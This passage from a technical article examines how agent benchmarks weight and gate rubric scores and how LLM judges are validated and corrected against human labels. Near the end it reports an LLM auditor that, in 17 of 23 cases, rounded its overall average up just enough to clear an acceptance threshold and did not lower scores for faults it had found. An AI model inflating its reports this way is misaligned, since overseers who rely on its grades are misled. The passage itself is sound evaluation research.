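This gives a *w* of 57–59%. The same calculation for o1 with the iterative scaffold gives 51–56%. The estimate is imprecise because the weights vary between papers. Code seems to carry a little over half the points, although it makes up only 44% of the leaves. An agent that wrote perfect code for all 20 papers but never ran any of it would probably score slightly above 50%.

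The physics benchmark *PRBench* bases 60% of the score on the accuracy of the reproduced data, 30% on the code, and 5% each on understanding the method and delivering all the required files. An agent that earned no points for the data but full marks for everything else would score 40%, compared with 75% if the four parts had equal weights.

The best PRBench agent scored 78% on method, 43% on code, 21% on data and 92% on completeness. The agent's overall score is 34% under PRBench's weights but would be 58.5% under equal weights. The choice of weights, made before any agent started work, therefore changes the score by nearly 25 points.

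Equal weights wouldn't change the order of the six agents that PRBench tested. If only data accuracy counted, DeepSeek V3.2, now fourth, would swap places with GLM-5, now last. Those two are less than two points apart on data accuracy, so the swap may be noise. On this benchmark, the choice of weights matters much more for judging how good an agent is than for choosing between agents.

The depth of the tree can also affect a score. To cut grading costs, Starace and colleagues tried collapsing a PaperBench rubric to fewer levels. Below a chosen depth, they merged all the requirements in a branch into one text, and the judge scored the whole branch between 0 and 1 instead of marking each leaf yes or no. The judge, rather than the formula, then weighs the merged requirements.

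Starace and colleagues tested this on one submission for a reinforcement learning paper whose rubric has 361 leaves, grading the submission three times at each depth. With three levels, the total was already close to the full rubric's score, at about a tenth of the cost. They call the result preliminary and say they also saw cases where the method worked badly. A matching total is weak evidence anyway, because a judge can score one branch too high and another too low and still reach the right total. Collapsing a rubric also removes the leaf verdicts needed to recalculate the score under a different rule.

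### Prerequisite rules

A *prerequisite rule* withholds credit for a criterion until the submission meets the criteria it depends on. Applying the rule requires a dependency graph, a record of which criteria depend on which. PaperBench has no such graph. Its rubrics put later steps after earlier ones, but Starace and colleagues acknowledge that this order doesn't specify exactly which earlier requirements a later one needs, and they suggest dependency graphs for future work.

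PaperBench has no graph of prerequisites, so it adds up leaves as if they were unrelated. If 50 leaves fail, the verdicts don't show whether the agent made 50 mistakes or one mistake in a data loader that every experiment uses. A scorer also can't automatically withdraw the credit for an experiment that ran on the wrong data. Treating every earlier leaf as a prerequisite would be too strict, since an error in one experiment would cancel the credit for unrelated experiments listed after it.

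DevAI does have a dependency graph. Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-as-a-Judge*, built it from 55 small AI development tasks with 365 requirements. They tested three agent frameworks running GPT-4o, and three human experts agreed on a verdict for each requirement. The researchers then scored those verdicts with and without the prerequisite rule:

| | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
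|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements met, ignoring prerequisites | 22.13% | 44.80% | 42.89% |
| Requirements met, with prerequisites | 6.55% | 28.96% | 28.68% |
| Tasks with every requirement met | 0% | 1.81% | 1.81% |

GPT-Pilot and OpenHands lost about a third of their credit under the prerequisite rule, and MetaGPT lost 70%. MetaGPT's score fell from about half of OpenHands' to less than a quarter. Much of what MetaGPT got right evidently depended on something it had got wrong. People did the grading, so a lenient LLM judge can't explain the difference.

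The rule can understate what an agent achieved if the graph contains an unnecessary dependency. For example, one DevAI task asks for images with hidden text and has three requirements, each depending on the one before. The agent must write the script in a particular file by following a blog post, produce 1080p images in the right folder, and hide the word "FUTURE" in some of them. An agent that hides the word perfectly in images of the wrong size meets the first and third requirements but gets credit only for the first, even though hiding a word doesn't require 1080p.

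The direction of the dependencies also matters. In DevAI, credit for later work depends on sound earlier work, so an agent can't earn a point for plotting results from a model it never trained properly. But the agent keeps its points for code that never ran, because the code comes first. In the ten-leaf example, a DevAI-style rule would leave the flat average at 60% if the one completed experiment depended only on correct code. The rule that reduced the score to 30% instead makes credit for code depend on a later run. A grader worried about points for plausible but untested code needs this second kind of rule, and DevAI's figures don't show how much it would lower scores.

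The gap between partial and complete success can be small even when a rubric has prerequisites. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh et al., 2026) tested agents on 300 tasks in web applications, such as finding a flight or updating a customer record. Each task has a small set of criteria, and a criterion fails automatically if one it depends on has failed. Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol had a partial score of 75.0% and fully completed 62.3% of the tasks. It earned about a third of the credit on average on the tasks it didn't fully complete. The 12.7-point gap is much smaller than on the research benchmarks, probably because the tasks are shorter and the agent is newer.

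### Pass marks and credit for finishing

A pass mark turns a score into a yes or no without requiring perfection. In *AgencyBench* (2026), a benchmark of long agent tasks, an agent passes a task by scoring at least 60%. The submission in the ten-leaf example would just pass under that rule if scored by the flat average. It would fail with a 70% pass mark and fall far short of the 90% that PaperBenchX requires for a full reproduction.

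A pass mark can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose one agent scores 69% on every task, and another scores 70% on half the tasks and 0% on the rest. With a pass mark of 70%, the first agent passes none of the tasks and the second passes half, although their average scores are 69% and 35%. Reporting the pass rate at several pass marks, or the score for each task, would reveal the reversal.

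A pass mark on the total also lets strong parts make up for weak ones. *PRBench* prevents this by requiring more than 90% on each of its four dimensions. An agent with 84% on data and full marks on everything else would total 90.4%, which would pass a 90% mark on the total but fail PRBench's test. The best agent averaged only 21% on data, so a slightly lower pass mark would probably have made little difference to the 0% completion rate.

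Another way to reward finished work is to reserve part of the credit for it. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, tested agents on 175 office tasks in a simulated software company. Each task has several checkpoints, which are worth different numbers of points, and programs check most of them. The score for a task is:

score = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × (1 if the agent passed every checkpoint, otherwise 0)

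An agent that earns 90% of the points without finishing scores 45%, and one that earns them all scores 100%. In the ten-leaf example, the formula would halve the flat average to 30%. Counting only code that ran would give the same score, but only by coincidence, because the formula halves the score of any unfinished task, whether or not the code ran.

The best model that Xu and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and had an average score of 39.3%. The formula makes it possible to recover the ordinary partial credit:

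2 × 39.3 − 30.3 = 48.3%

Reserving half the credit therefore lowered the score by 9 points. The same figures show that success was concentrated in certain tasks. If the agent had a 48.3% chance of passing each checkpoint, independently of the others, it would complete only 23% of tasks with two checkpoints and fewer of those with more. It actually completed 30.3% of all tasks, and it earned only about 26% of the points on the rest. This agent tended either to finish a task or to get stuck early, and partial credit adds relatively little to the score when that happens.

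Readers need the completion rate to interpret a combined score like this. An agent that earned 78.6% of the points on every task but finished none would also score 39.3%. Xu and colleagues publish both figures, so readers can tell these cases apart.

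## Checking an LLM judge against human graders

Every scoring rule takes the judge's verdicts as input, so wrong verdicts give a wrong score even if the rule is sound. Researchers measure how often a judge is wrong by running an agreement study, in which people and the judge grade the same work.

The researchers sample some submissions, ideally from agents of varying ability. People decide whether each submission meets each criterion, and the researchers treat these verdicts, called *gold labels*, as correct. The judge then grades the same submissions on the same criteria. The researchers count how often the judge and the people agree, how often only the judge marks a criterion as met, and how often only the people do.

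Human graders who can see the judge's verdicts may shift their own towards them. *CheckerBench* (2026), in which agents write programs that search code for vulnerabilities, therefore hid the judge's verdicts and reasons from its three annotators, along with the name of the model being graded. Researchers also need to switch off any rule that skips criteria. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a test of web-search agents, normally skips the rest of a branch in its rubric tree once an essential criterion fails, but it disabled this for the human comparison to check the judge on every criterion.

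Human grading is slow, so samples tend to be small. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark of financial spreadsheets, compared its judge with experts on 1,152 verdicts, but these came from only 12 attempts. If a judge misreads one file, it can get dozens of related criteria wrong, so these verdicts are much weaker evidence than the same number on separate pieces of work.

### Measures of agreement

Suppose people have labelled 100 criteria, of which 50 are met and 50 unmet. Two judges grade the same criteria:

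| | Gold label: met | Gold label: unmet |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge says met | 48 | 15 |
| Lenient judge says unmet | 2 | 35 |
| Harsh judge says met | 35 | 2 |
| Harsh judge says unmet | 15 | 48 |

The lenient judge agrees with the gold labels on 48 + 35 = 83 criteria, or 83%. Its *true positive rate*, the share of met criteria that it marks as met, is 48/50 = 96%. Its *false positive rate*, the share of unmet criteria that it marks as met, is 15/50 = 30%. Three other measures are common:

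- *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the judge's accuracy on met criteria (96%) and on unmet ones (35/50 = 70%), which is 83%.
- *Macro F1* combines precision and recall. For the label "met", precision is the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that are right (48/63 = 76%), and recall is the true positive rate (96%). F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.85. The same calculation for "unmet" gives 0.80, and the average of the two is 0.83.
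- *Cohen's kappa* measures agreement beyond chance. The lenient judge says "met" 63% of the time and the gold labels say it 50% of the time, so unrelated verdicts with those shares would agree on 0.63 × 0.5 + 0.37 × 0.5 = 50% of criteria. Kappa is (0.83 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.66.

The harsh judge gets the same results as the lenient one on all four measures, with 83% agreement, 83% balanced accuracy, a macro F1 of 0.83 and a kappa of 0.66. But the lenient judge would score this work at 63% and the harsh one at 37%, when the gold labels give 50%. Only the true and false positive rates, or the counts in the table, distinguish the two.

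Published counts also show that judges with similar overall agreement with people can err mostly in opposite directions. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) checked an LLM judge of answers to legal questions and found 88.3% agreement with people. The judge passed 85% of the answers that people called correct and 3% of those they called incorrect, so its overall pass rate was 62%, compared with 72% for people. On one set of 100 verdicts in CheckerBench, the judge, Claude Opus 5, agreed with people 89% of the time. It accepted 7 of the 37 items that people had rejected (19%) and rejected 4 of the 63 that they had accepted (6%).

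*CheckerBench* has four such sets on whether to accept an agent's work. Together they show that errors can cancel in a total. People accepted 281 of the 400 items and the judge accepted 285, a difference of one percentage point. But the judge accepted 18 of the 119 items that people had rejected (15%) and rejected 14 of the 281 that people had accepted (5%). These errors nearly cancelled because most of the work was good. On a submission that deserved no points, the same false positive rate would produce a score of about 15%.

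Plain agreement is also misleading when nearly all the labels are the same. In *RubricAtlas* (2026), two LLM judges looked for specified faults in research reports. One found 262 faults in 25,164 checks and the other found 151, and they agreed 99.0% of the time. Kappa was only 0.39, because nearly all the agreement came from checks where neither judge found a fault. These figures imply that both judges flagged only about 80 of the roughly 330 faults that either one flagged.

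*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends publishing false acceptance and false rejection rates, overall and for each criterion. It also recommends grouping verdicts by question when calculating error margins, because verdicts on the same question tend to be right or wrong together.

### JudgeEval, the test of PaperBench's judge

Starace and colleagues built a dataset called JudgeEval to test judges for PaperBench. It contains partial replications of five papers, four from PaperBench and one from its development set. Each replication either started from scratch or adapted the original authors' code. The researchers graded every leaf by hand and then ran their judge program, SimpleJudge, with five different models. The figures for the judges are F1 scores, averaged across papers:

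| Judge model | All leaves | Code Development | Execution | Result Match | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random verdicts | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 | $0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.78 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.80 | $72 |
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 | $830 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 | $66 |

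Starace and colleagues chose o3-mini because it nearly matched o1 at less than a tenth of the cost. They concluded that it was a reasonable stand-in for a human judge, although less accurate than an expert.

The o3-mini judge does much better on results than on code. On Result Match leaves, its F1 is about 90% of the way from the score for random verdicts to a perfect score. It is about two thirds of the way on Execution leaves and only half on Code Development leaves. This order makes sense because the judge grades a result by comparing recorded numbers with the paper, but to grade code it has to read the program and work out whether it would do what the paper describes.

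The judge is least accurate on Code Development leaves, which contribute most to the scores. These leaves carry a little over half the points in PaperBench, and the early agents earned almost nothing elsewhere. By the same estimate of the weights, at least 20 points of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 21.0% score came from Code Development. That agent scored only 0.7% on the leaves where the judge's F1 was 0.94.

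An F1 of 0.72 could mean that the code scores are too high or too low. If a weak submission meets 20% of the code criteria, the lenient invented judge gives it 0.2 × 96% + 0.8 × 30% = 43%, and the harsh one gives it 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 4% = 17%. A grader who knows both rates for a judge can reverse this calculation to correct a score, but the published JudgeEval tables give only averages, not counts of each kind of error.

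The o3-mini judge's overall precision and recall are both 0.83. The two tend to be equal when undeserved passes and undeserved failures are about equally common, so the judge was probably neither strongly lenient nor strongly harsh overall on these submissions. However, the average could combine lenient grading on one paper with harsh grading on another, and it doesn't separate out the balance of errors on code leaves.

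The agents' scores provide better evidence against extreme leniency. A judge with a false positive rate of 30% would give even worthless submissions about 30%. But SimpleJudge gave Gemini 2.0 Flash an average of 5.0% on Code Development, so its false positive rate on those submissions can't have been much above 5%. It also gave o1 an average of zero on Result Match, so it awarded almost no undeserved points there, although some of those zeros were automatic because the agent had not written a `reproduce.sh`.

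The judge's false positive rate could be low on the weakest agents' work and considerably higher on the work of an agent that writes a lot of plausible code. Gemini 2.0 Flash's repositories probably contained little code, and rejecting a criterion is easy when the relevant code doesn't exist. A long, tidy repository with a mistake in the training loop is much harder to grade.

JudgeEval can't show whether a judge grades agents' work accurately, because its replications were written from scratch or based on the original authors' code, and Starace and colleagues describe none of them as an agent's work. Code adapted from the original is usually competent, and its gaps may be obvious. Agents may leave different faults, such as a function that has the right name but returns a constant. Tests that plant such faults check more directly whether a judge catches them.

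Evidence from law suggests that an LLM judge's agreement with human graders can depend on whether a person or an LLM wrote the work. *BenGER* (2026) compared LLM judges with people who had graded answers to German legal problems. Judge and human scores for the correctness of the result had a correlation of 0.76 for answers written by people and 0.62 for answers written by LLMs. One judge, GPT-5.4-mini, passed a statistical test of whether it could replace a human grader on the human-written answers but failed it on the LLM-written ones, though this comparison used only five graders.

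The 0.83 figure also applies only to o3-mini, a judge model from early 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 gave Qwen its PaperBench score of 93.0, so JudgeEval's results for o3-mini can't show whether that score is too high.

### RuVerBench: judges on agents' own work

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, June 2026) introduced RuVerBench, a larger test of newer judges on work that agents actually produced. Each of its 2,458 items pairs one criterion with one piece of work, either a research report that an agent wrote after searching for sources or the complete log of a coding agent's session.

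A hired team and an internal team labelled everything independently. They agreed on 90.4% of the items, with a kappa of 0.81, and the researchers then resolved each disagreement by rechecking the evidence. The scores below are balanced accuracies against the resolved labels, averaged over four categories of criteria for the judges:

| | Research reports | Coding sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria met / unmet | 631 / 984 | 698 / 145 |
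| Average length in tokens | 7,100 | 49,400 |
| Hired human team | 95.4 | 94.8 |
| Internal human team | 93.6 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |

The best judge in each column is about as accurate as the average of the two human teams. The comparison slightly favours the human teams because the final labels came from reconciling their own verdicts. The highest agreement a judge can reach with people is therefore well below 100%, and a judge that reaches 90% may be nearly as good as the available graders.

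On coding sessions, a judge that marked every criterion as met would agree with the gold labels 83% of the time, because 698 of the 843 criteria are met. Peng and colleagues therefore report balanced accuracy, which would be 50% for such a judge.

The coding figures do not directly measure how well these models would grade PaperBench, because many of the coding criteria concern conduct during the session, such as whether the agent read a file before editing it, used its tools correctly or followed the project's rules. A judge can check these in the log without working out whether a training algorithm is right.

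Peng and colleagues read the strongest judges' errors and found two main kinds. In the first, the judge accepts partial evidence as complete. One criterion required a report to use only information from 2019 to 2023. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked it as met because the report stated that time frame, even though the report also used evidence from other years. In the second, the judge adds a requirement that isn't in the criterion. Claude Opus 4.7 failed a report that described a filter for code copied from public repositories, because the report didn't explicitly call the filter a necessary safeguard.

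A judge inflates a score when it accepts partial evidence and lowers it when it adds requirements. Whether a verdict counts as an error also depends on the instructions to the human graders. RuVerBench required graders to mark a criterion as unmet if any required detail was missing, and not to count an agent's plan to do something as doing it. A judge that seems too lenient compared with these labels might agree with labels from more forgiving graders.

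### Lenient and strict judges

Models with similar accuracy can differ in how strictly they grade. On coding sessions, Peng and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional steps as required, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were more permissive and sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 was permissive, while Claude Opus 4.7 was strict about facts and formatting. A developer therefore has to test how lenient a model is on the kind of work it will grade.

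The errors of these three models overlapped by only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding sessions. Taking a majority vote might therefore remove many of the errors, since the other two models would often outvote one that was wrong.

Differences in leniency between judges can shift scores by several points. In *RubricAtlas*, two judges graded the same 989 reports and agreed on 85.4% of more than 81,000 verdicts. One gave a yes verdict on 56% of the criteria and the other on 48%, and the stricter judge's scores were 8 points lower on average. The ranking of the agents barely changed. Among pairs of agents that were more than a point apart under the first judge, only one pair in 36 swapped places under the second.

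Stronger judges may give lower scores. *MBABench-2.0* found that stronger judge models flagged more faults in the same spreadsheets. If this holds for research code, upgrading a benchmark's judge could lower scores even though the agents haven't changed, and older scores from a weaker judge could be inflated by comparison.

Some judges are too harsh on code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that LLMs systematically reject correct code when checking programs against their requirements, which it calls "overcorrection". The harsh legal judge similarly failed correct answers for not being specific enough. When grading a replication, such a judge would deny points to an agent that solved a problem correctly but in an unexpected way.

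### Prompt wording, batching and voting

Changing only the instructions can make the same model a better or worse judge. Peng and colleagues tried a strict prompt, which required explicit and complete evidence to pass a criterion, and a flexible one, which accepted equivalent wording. On coding sessions, the strict prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's score as a judge by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 8.5, but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. The flexible prompt lowered the scores of five of the six models. This may be because strict instructions help a judge that is too permissive but lead an already careful one to add requirements.

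The smaller changes in this experiment are hard to interpret because it used a fifth of RuVerBench. If the proportions stayed the same, that sample would contain about 29 unmet coding criteria, and a different verdict on one of them would move the overall score by nearly two points.

Irrelevant wording in the prompt can also change a judge's verdicts. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) had judges choose the better of two pieces of code while varying only the prompt. Adding a distraction lowered a GPT-based judge's accuracy at choosing between software tests from 77.5% to 62.5%. Anyone who changes the judge's prompt after an agreement study therefore needs to repeat the study.

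Developers can save money by asking for several verdicts in one call. For research reports, Peng and colleagues found that this batching had small and mixed effects. For coding sessions, however, Kimi K2.6 lost 20 points of balanced accuracy with only two criteria per call, and GLM-5.1 lost 35 points with five, which would take it from about 81 to roughly what random verdicts would score. The evidence in a coding session is scattered through tens of thousands of tokens, and the judge has to find all of it for every criterion. SimpleJudge grades each PaperBench leaf in a separate call, which avoids this problem but makes it more expensive.

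Repeating the same call and taking the majority verdict helps only with random errors. Suppose a judge is right about a certain criterion 70% of the time. The majority of three verdicts is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78%

Taking five verdicts raises the majority's accuracy to 84%. But voting lowers accuracy on criteria the judge usually gets wrong. If the judge is right about a criterion only 30% of the time, the majority of three verdicts is right 22% of the time and the majority of five 16%.

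In RuVerBench, most of the benefit of voting came from the first three to five votes, and the gain on coding sessions was at most 4.5 points. GPT-OSS-120B gained 0.6 points with three votes but lost 3.6 with nine, because there were about a fifth of the criteria on which it was usually wrong.

Some judges hardly vary between runs. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, Claude Opus 4.5 graded 30 answers five times and gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of 510 criteria, so voting across runs could barely change its scores. This consistency doesn't show that the judge is accurate, since a judge that marked every criterion as met would also be perfectly consistent.

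### Yes-or-no verdicts or three levels

A judge can also have a middle option. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, graded reports by three commercial research agents against 2,593 criteria written by people. Each criterion could be satisfied, partially satisfied for half credit, or not satisfied. They then produced yes-or-no results by counting every partial verdict as a failure:

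| Agent | Score with half credit | Score with yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 67.7% | 61.5% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 66.4% | 59.7% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 56.6% | 48.7% |

Half credit raised the scores by 6 to 8 points and left the ranking unchanged. The increase is inflation by the yes-or-no standard, but it may be deserved if the reports partly met some criteria.

The three judge models agreed with human experts much more on the yes-or-no version than on the three-level version, with macro F1 scores of 0.72 to 0.76 compared with 0.53 to 0.57. Sharma and colleagues concluded that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell agents apart.

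The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion. The yes-or-no verdicts are the three-level verdicts with "partially" and "not satisfied" merged, so every disagreement between those two disappears even if the judge is no more accurate. Random guessing also scores lower with three equally common labels (0.33) than with two (0.50). Measured as a share of the distance from guessing to perfect agreement, the average is about 46% for yes or no and 32% for three levels. Agreement is still higher for yes or no, but the gap is smaller than in the raw figures.

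The wording of the criteria mattered as much as the number of levels. Adding a short example to each criterion raised agreement on yes-or-no verdicts by 1 to 3 points, but having an LLM expand and rephrase the criteria lowered it by about 20 points, from 0.76 to 0.56 for Gemini's reports. So a well-tested judge can become unreliable if an LLM later rewrites the rubric.

### Grading the whole rubric at once

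PaperBench is built on the assumption that many small verdicts are more reliable than one large one. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, tested a similar assumption. In one method, the judge received the complete rubric and gave a single score. In another, the judge assessed each item in a separate call, and the answers were added up.

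Two of their datasets had item lists. BioTAQ consists of 48 written answers about biology techniques. TwistDNA consists of logs from agents that tried to order DNA through a supplier's software, which makes it the closer match to a research agent. The table gives the average distance between the judge's score and the experts' score, as a percentage of the scale, so lower is better:

| Judge model | BioTAQ, whole rubric | BioTAQ, item by item | TwistDNA, whole rubric | TwistDNA, item by item |
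|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0 | 14.4 | 3.8 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o | 13.1 | 14.6 | 4.5 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2 | 13.6 | 4.1 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5 | 14.8 | 10.5 | 13.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3 | 15.5 | 6.0 | 8.1 |

On TwistDNA, the single score was closer to the experts' with every model. On BioTAQ, it was closer with the two larger GPT models, while item-by-item grading was closer with the other three. Most of these differences are within the margin of error. A third method, in which a model first split a descriptive rubric into weighted sub-criteria, did clearly worse on a test about harmful requests, where GPT-4.1's error rose from 9.8% to 23.5%. Dev and colleagues recommend grading the whole rubric at once by default, and trying item-by-item grading with smaller models or long lists of items.

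This seems to contradict the finding that batching harms accuracy, but Peng and colleagues checked every verdict, while Dev and colleagues checked only the total, where errors can cancel out. A single score may therefore be enough for a developer who needs only the total.

Other differences may keep the RAND results from extending to PaperBench. The longest BioTAQ rubric has 22 items, while PaperBench rubrics average 416 leaves. Dev and colleagues also left out reasoning models such as o3-mini, which work through a problem before answering.

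Letting the judge calculate the overall score can also inflate it. In *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), an LLM auditor graded research artifacts on several dimensions and reported an overall average. In 17 of 23 cases, it rounded that average up just enough to clear the threshold for acceptance. It also correctly described serious planted faults without lowering the relevant score as far as the rubric required. The paper recommends having the LLM list its findings and using a fixed formula to calculate the verdict from them. PaperBench already uses a fixed formula to combine the judge's grades on the leaves of its rubric.

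### Reference solutions and judges that are agents

An LLM judge grades research code more accurately when it can compare the code with a correct solution. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026) tested agents on converting neuroscience datasets for reuse and had other agents judge each part of the conversion code. When the judges received the researchers' own solution and an explanation of the choices behind it, they had a balanced accuracy of 76% against a human evaluator. They did noticeably worse without those materials.

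LLM judges also agree more with one another when they have an answer key. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used one panel of three models to decide whether reviews had found known errors in scientific papers, and the correlations between the models' verdicts were 0.90 to 0.93. Another panel judged whether other criticisms were valid, without a key, and its correlations were only 0.32 to 0.58. A PaperBench judge is somewhere between these cases because it has the paper, and sometimes notes that the agent doesn't see, but no correct repository to compare with.

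The 76% for neuroscience code is well below the best judges' scores on RuVerBench. The tasks differ too much for a precise comparison, but the lower figure is probably a better guide to how well judges grade research code, where a mistake may be one questionable choice in a program that otherwise looks fine.

The judge might also improve if it could act as an agent. SimpleJudge reads only the files and logs that its program selects, while an agent could open more files, run a function on a small input or check the shape of a dataset. Starace and colleagues cite the study that introduced DevAI as evidence that agent judges can be more accurate than ordinary LLM judges on some tasks.

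*Trace2Eval* (2026) compared a judge agent with two human annotators on 56 pieces of work by coding agents. The judge was less accurate on several criteria that required interpreting how a program runs or what it displays, and on some that required only reading the source code.

An agreement study may miss the judge's errors on criteria about whether code works. If the human graders only read the code, they can overlook the same bug as the judge. Both then mark the criterion as met, and their shared mistake counts as a correct verdict. The gold labels for these criteria are more trustworthy if the human graders have run the code.

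## Correcting a score for the judge's errors

A judge's true and false positive rates determine how far its errors move an average score. Let *t* be the true score, the share of criteria that the work really meets. The judge awards a point for each met criterion that it recognises and for each unmet criterion that it wrongly accepts. If TPR is the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate, then on average:

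observed score = t × TPR + (1 − t) × FPR

Work that meets nothing therefore scores the FPR instead of zero, and perfect work scores the TPR instead of 100%.

The two kinds of error cancel when undeserved passes and undeserved failures are equally common, which means (1 − t) × FPR = t × (1 − TPR). The true score at which this happens is:

t* = FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR)

The judge inflates true scores below t* and deflates those above it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%. Its errors cancel when the true score is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 75%, so it overrates any agent below that.

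The table applies the formula to the lenient and harsh judges invented earlier and to a third judge that is equally accurate on met and unmet criteria:

| Judge | TPR / FPR | Errors cancel at | True 5% | True 50% | True 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 96% / 30% | 88% | 33% | 63% | 93% |
| Even | 85% / 15% | 50% | 19% | 50% | 82% |
| Harsh | 70% / 4% | 12% | 7% | 37% | 67% |

Even the harsh judge slightly inflates the scores of the weakest work, because that work meets few criteria that the judge could wrongly mark as failed. If a judge's error rates are the same across agents and subtasks, weak agents and hard subtasks gain the most from its mistakes.

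On CheckerBench, for example, the judge's errors nearly cancel out. Its error rates imply that the errors would cancel out fully if people accepted about 75% of the work, and people accepted 70%.

### What judge errors do to a gap

Suppose an agent truly meets 30% of the code criteria and 2% of the result criteria, a gap of 28 points. The error rates below are illustrative and don't come from any benchmark:

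| | Code | Results | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 30% | 2% | 28 points |
| Same judge accuracy on both (TPR 85%, FPR 15%) | 36% | 16.4% | 19.6 points |
| Lax on code (85%, 25%), accurate on results (95%, 1%) | 43% | 2.9% | 40.1 points |

When the error rates are the same for both parts, undeserved passes raise the lower score more than the higher one. The observed gap between the scores is the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR, which is 0.7 here. From this judge's scores, a reader would think the agent matches about one result in six, when it matches one in 50.

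In the last row, the judge adds 13 points to the code score and almost nothing to the results, so nearly a third of the observed gap is judge error. Uneven errors can also shrink the gap. It would fall to about 21 points if the harsh judge graded the code and the accurate one graded the results.

PaperBench's judge is also more accurate on results than on code. The published JudgeEval figures don't show which kind of error is more common on code, so it is unknown whether the judge widens the gap.

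### Reversing the formula

Anyone who knows both error rates can solve the equation for the true score:

t = (observed − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. In the earlier example of a weak submission, it recovers the true 20% from both the lenient judge's 43.2%, as (43.2 − 30) / 66, and the harsh judge's 17.2%, as (17.2 − 4) / 66.

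The formula treats all criteria alike, but PaperBench weights them, and its judge's accuracy depends on the leaf type. A grader would therefore need to correct each leaf type separately, using error rates in which heavier leaves count more, and then combine the results. The correction should exclude criteria that a program fails automatically, such as every Execution leaf when `reproduce.sh` is missing, because the judge never graded them.

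The correction fails if TPR and FPR are equal, because the judge's verdicts then carry no information and the formula divides by zero. It can also produce impossible scores. If a judge with an assumed FPR of 15% and TPR of 85% gives an agent 5%, the corrected score is −14%. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, point out that no true score could have produced that combination of observed score and error rates. Chance can cause a small negative value, but a large one suggests that the assumed error rates don't fit this agent's work, and rounding it up to zero would hide that.

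### Uncertainty from a small labelled sample

Graders have to estimate the error rates from a limited number of human labels. Edwards and colleagues give a medical example of how much this can matter. Of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and given one false positive among 32 uninfected women. Correcting for the test's errors lowers the estimated infection rate from 5.3% to 2.4%, but the corrected estimate has a standard error of 3.7 points, larger than the estimate itself.

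The variance of the corrected score, which is the square of its standard error, shows where the uncertainty comes from:

variance = [observed × (1 − observed) / n + (1 − t)² × FPR × (1 − FPR) / U + t² × TPR × (1 − TPR) / M] / (TPR − FPR)²

Here *n* is the number of criteria that the judge graded, and *U* and *M* are the numbers of unmet and met criteria that people labelled to measure its error rates. In the HIV example, about four fifths of the variance comes from having only 32 uninfected women in the validation study. The same problem arises for an agent with a low score, so the labels on unmet criteria matter most. The variance is also divided by (TPR − FPR)², so it is larger when the judge is weak. Halving the difference between the two rates roughly doubles the standard error.

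The corrected score can be less precise than a plain average of the human labels. Under Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge that is equally accurate on met and unmet criteria must be right more than 85.4% of the time for the correction to be more precise than that average. At 90% accuracy, the correction is more precise only when the true score is between about 17% and 83%. Lee and colleagues tested seven LLM judges on predicting which chatbot answers people preferred, and none was accurate enough to beat the human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier set of questions.

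### Combining human and judge labels

*Prediction-powered inference* uses the same human labels differently. People label a random sample of the criteria that the judge has graded. The grader then adds the average difference between the human and judge verdicts on that sample to the judge's overall score:

corrected score = judge's score on everything + (human score on the sample − judge's score on the sample)

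Suppose the judge gives an agent 36% overall. On a random sample of 200 criteria, the judge gives 37% and people give 30%. The corrected score is 36 + (30 − 37) = 29%. Both of the judge's scores include its bias, so subtracting one from the other cancels the bias on average. In the applications *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) used to demonstrate this method, confidence intervals computed as if a model's predictions were true never contained the right answer.

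A later version, PPI++, gives the judge a weight λ:

corrected score = human score on the sample + λ × (judge's score on everything − judge's score on the sample)

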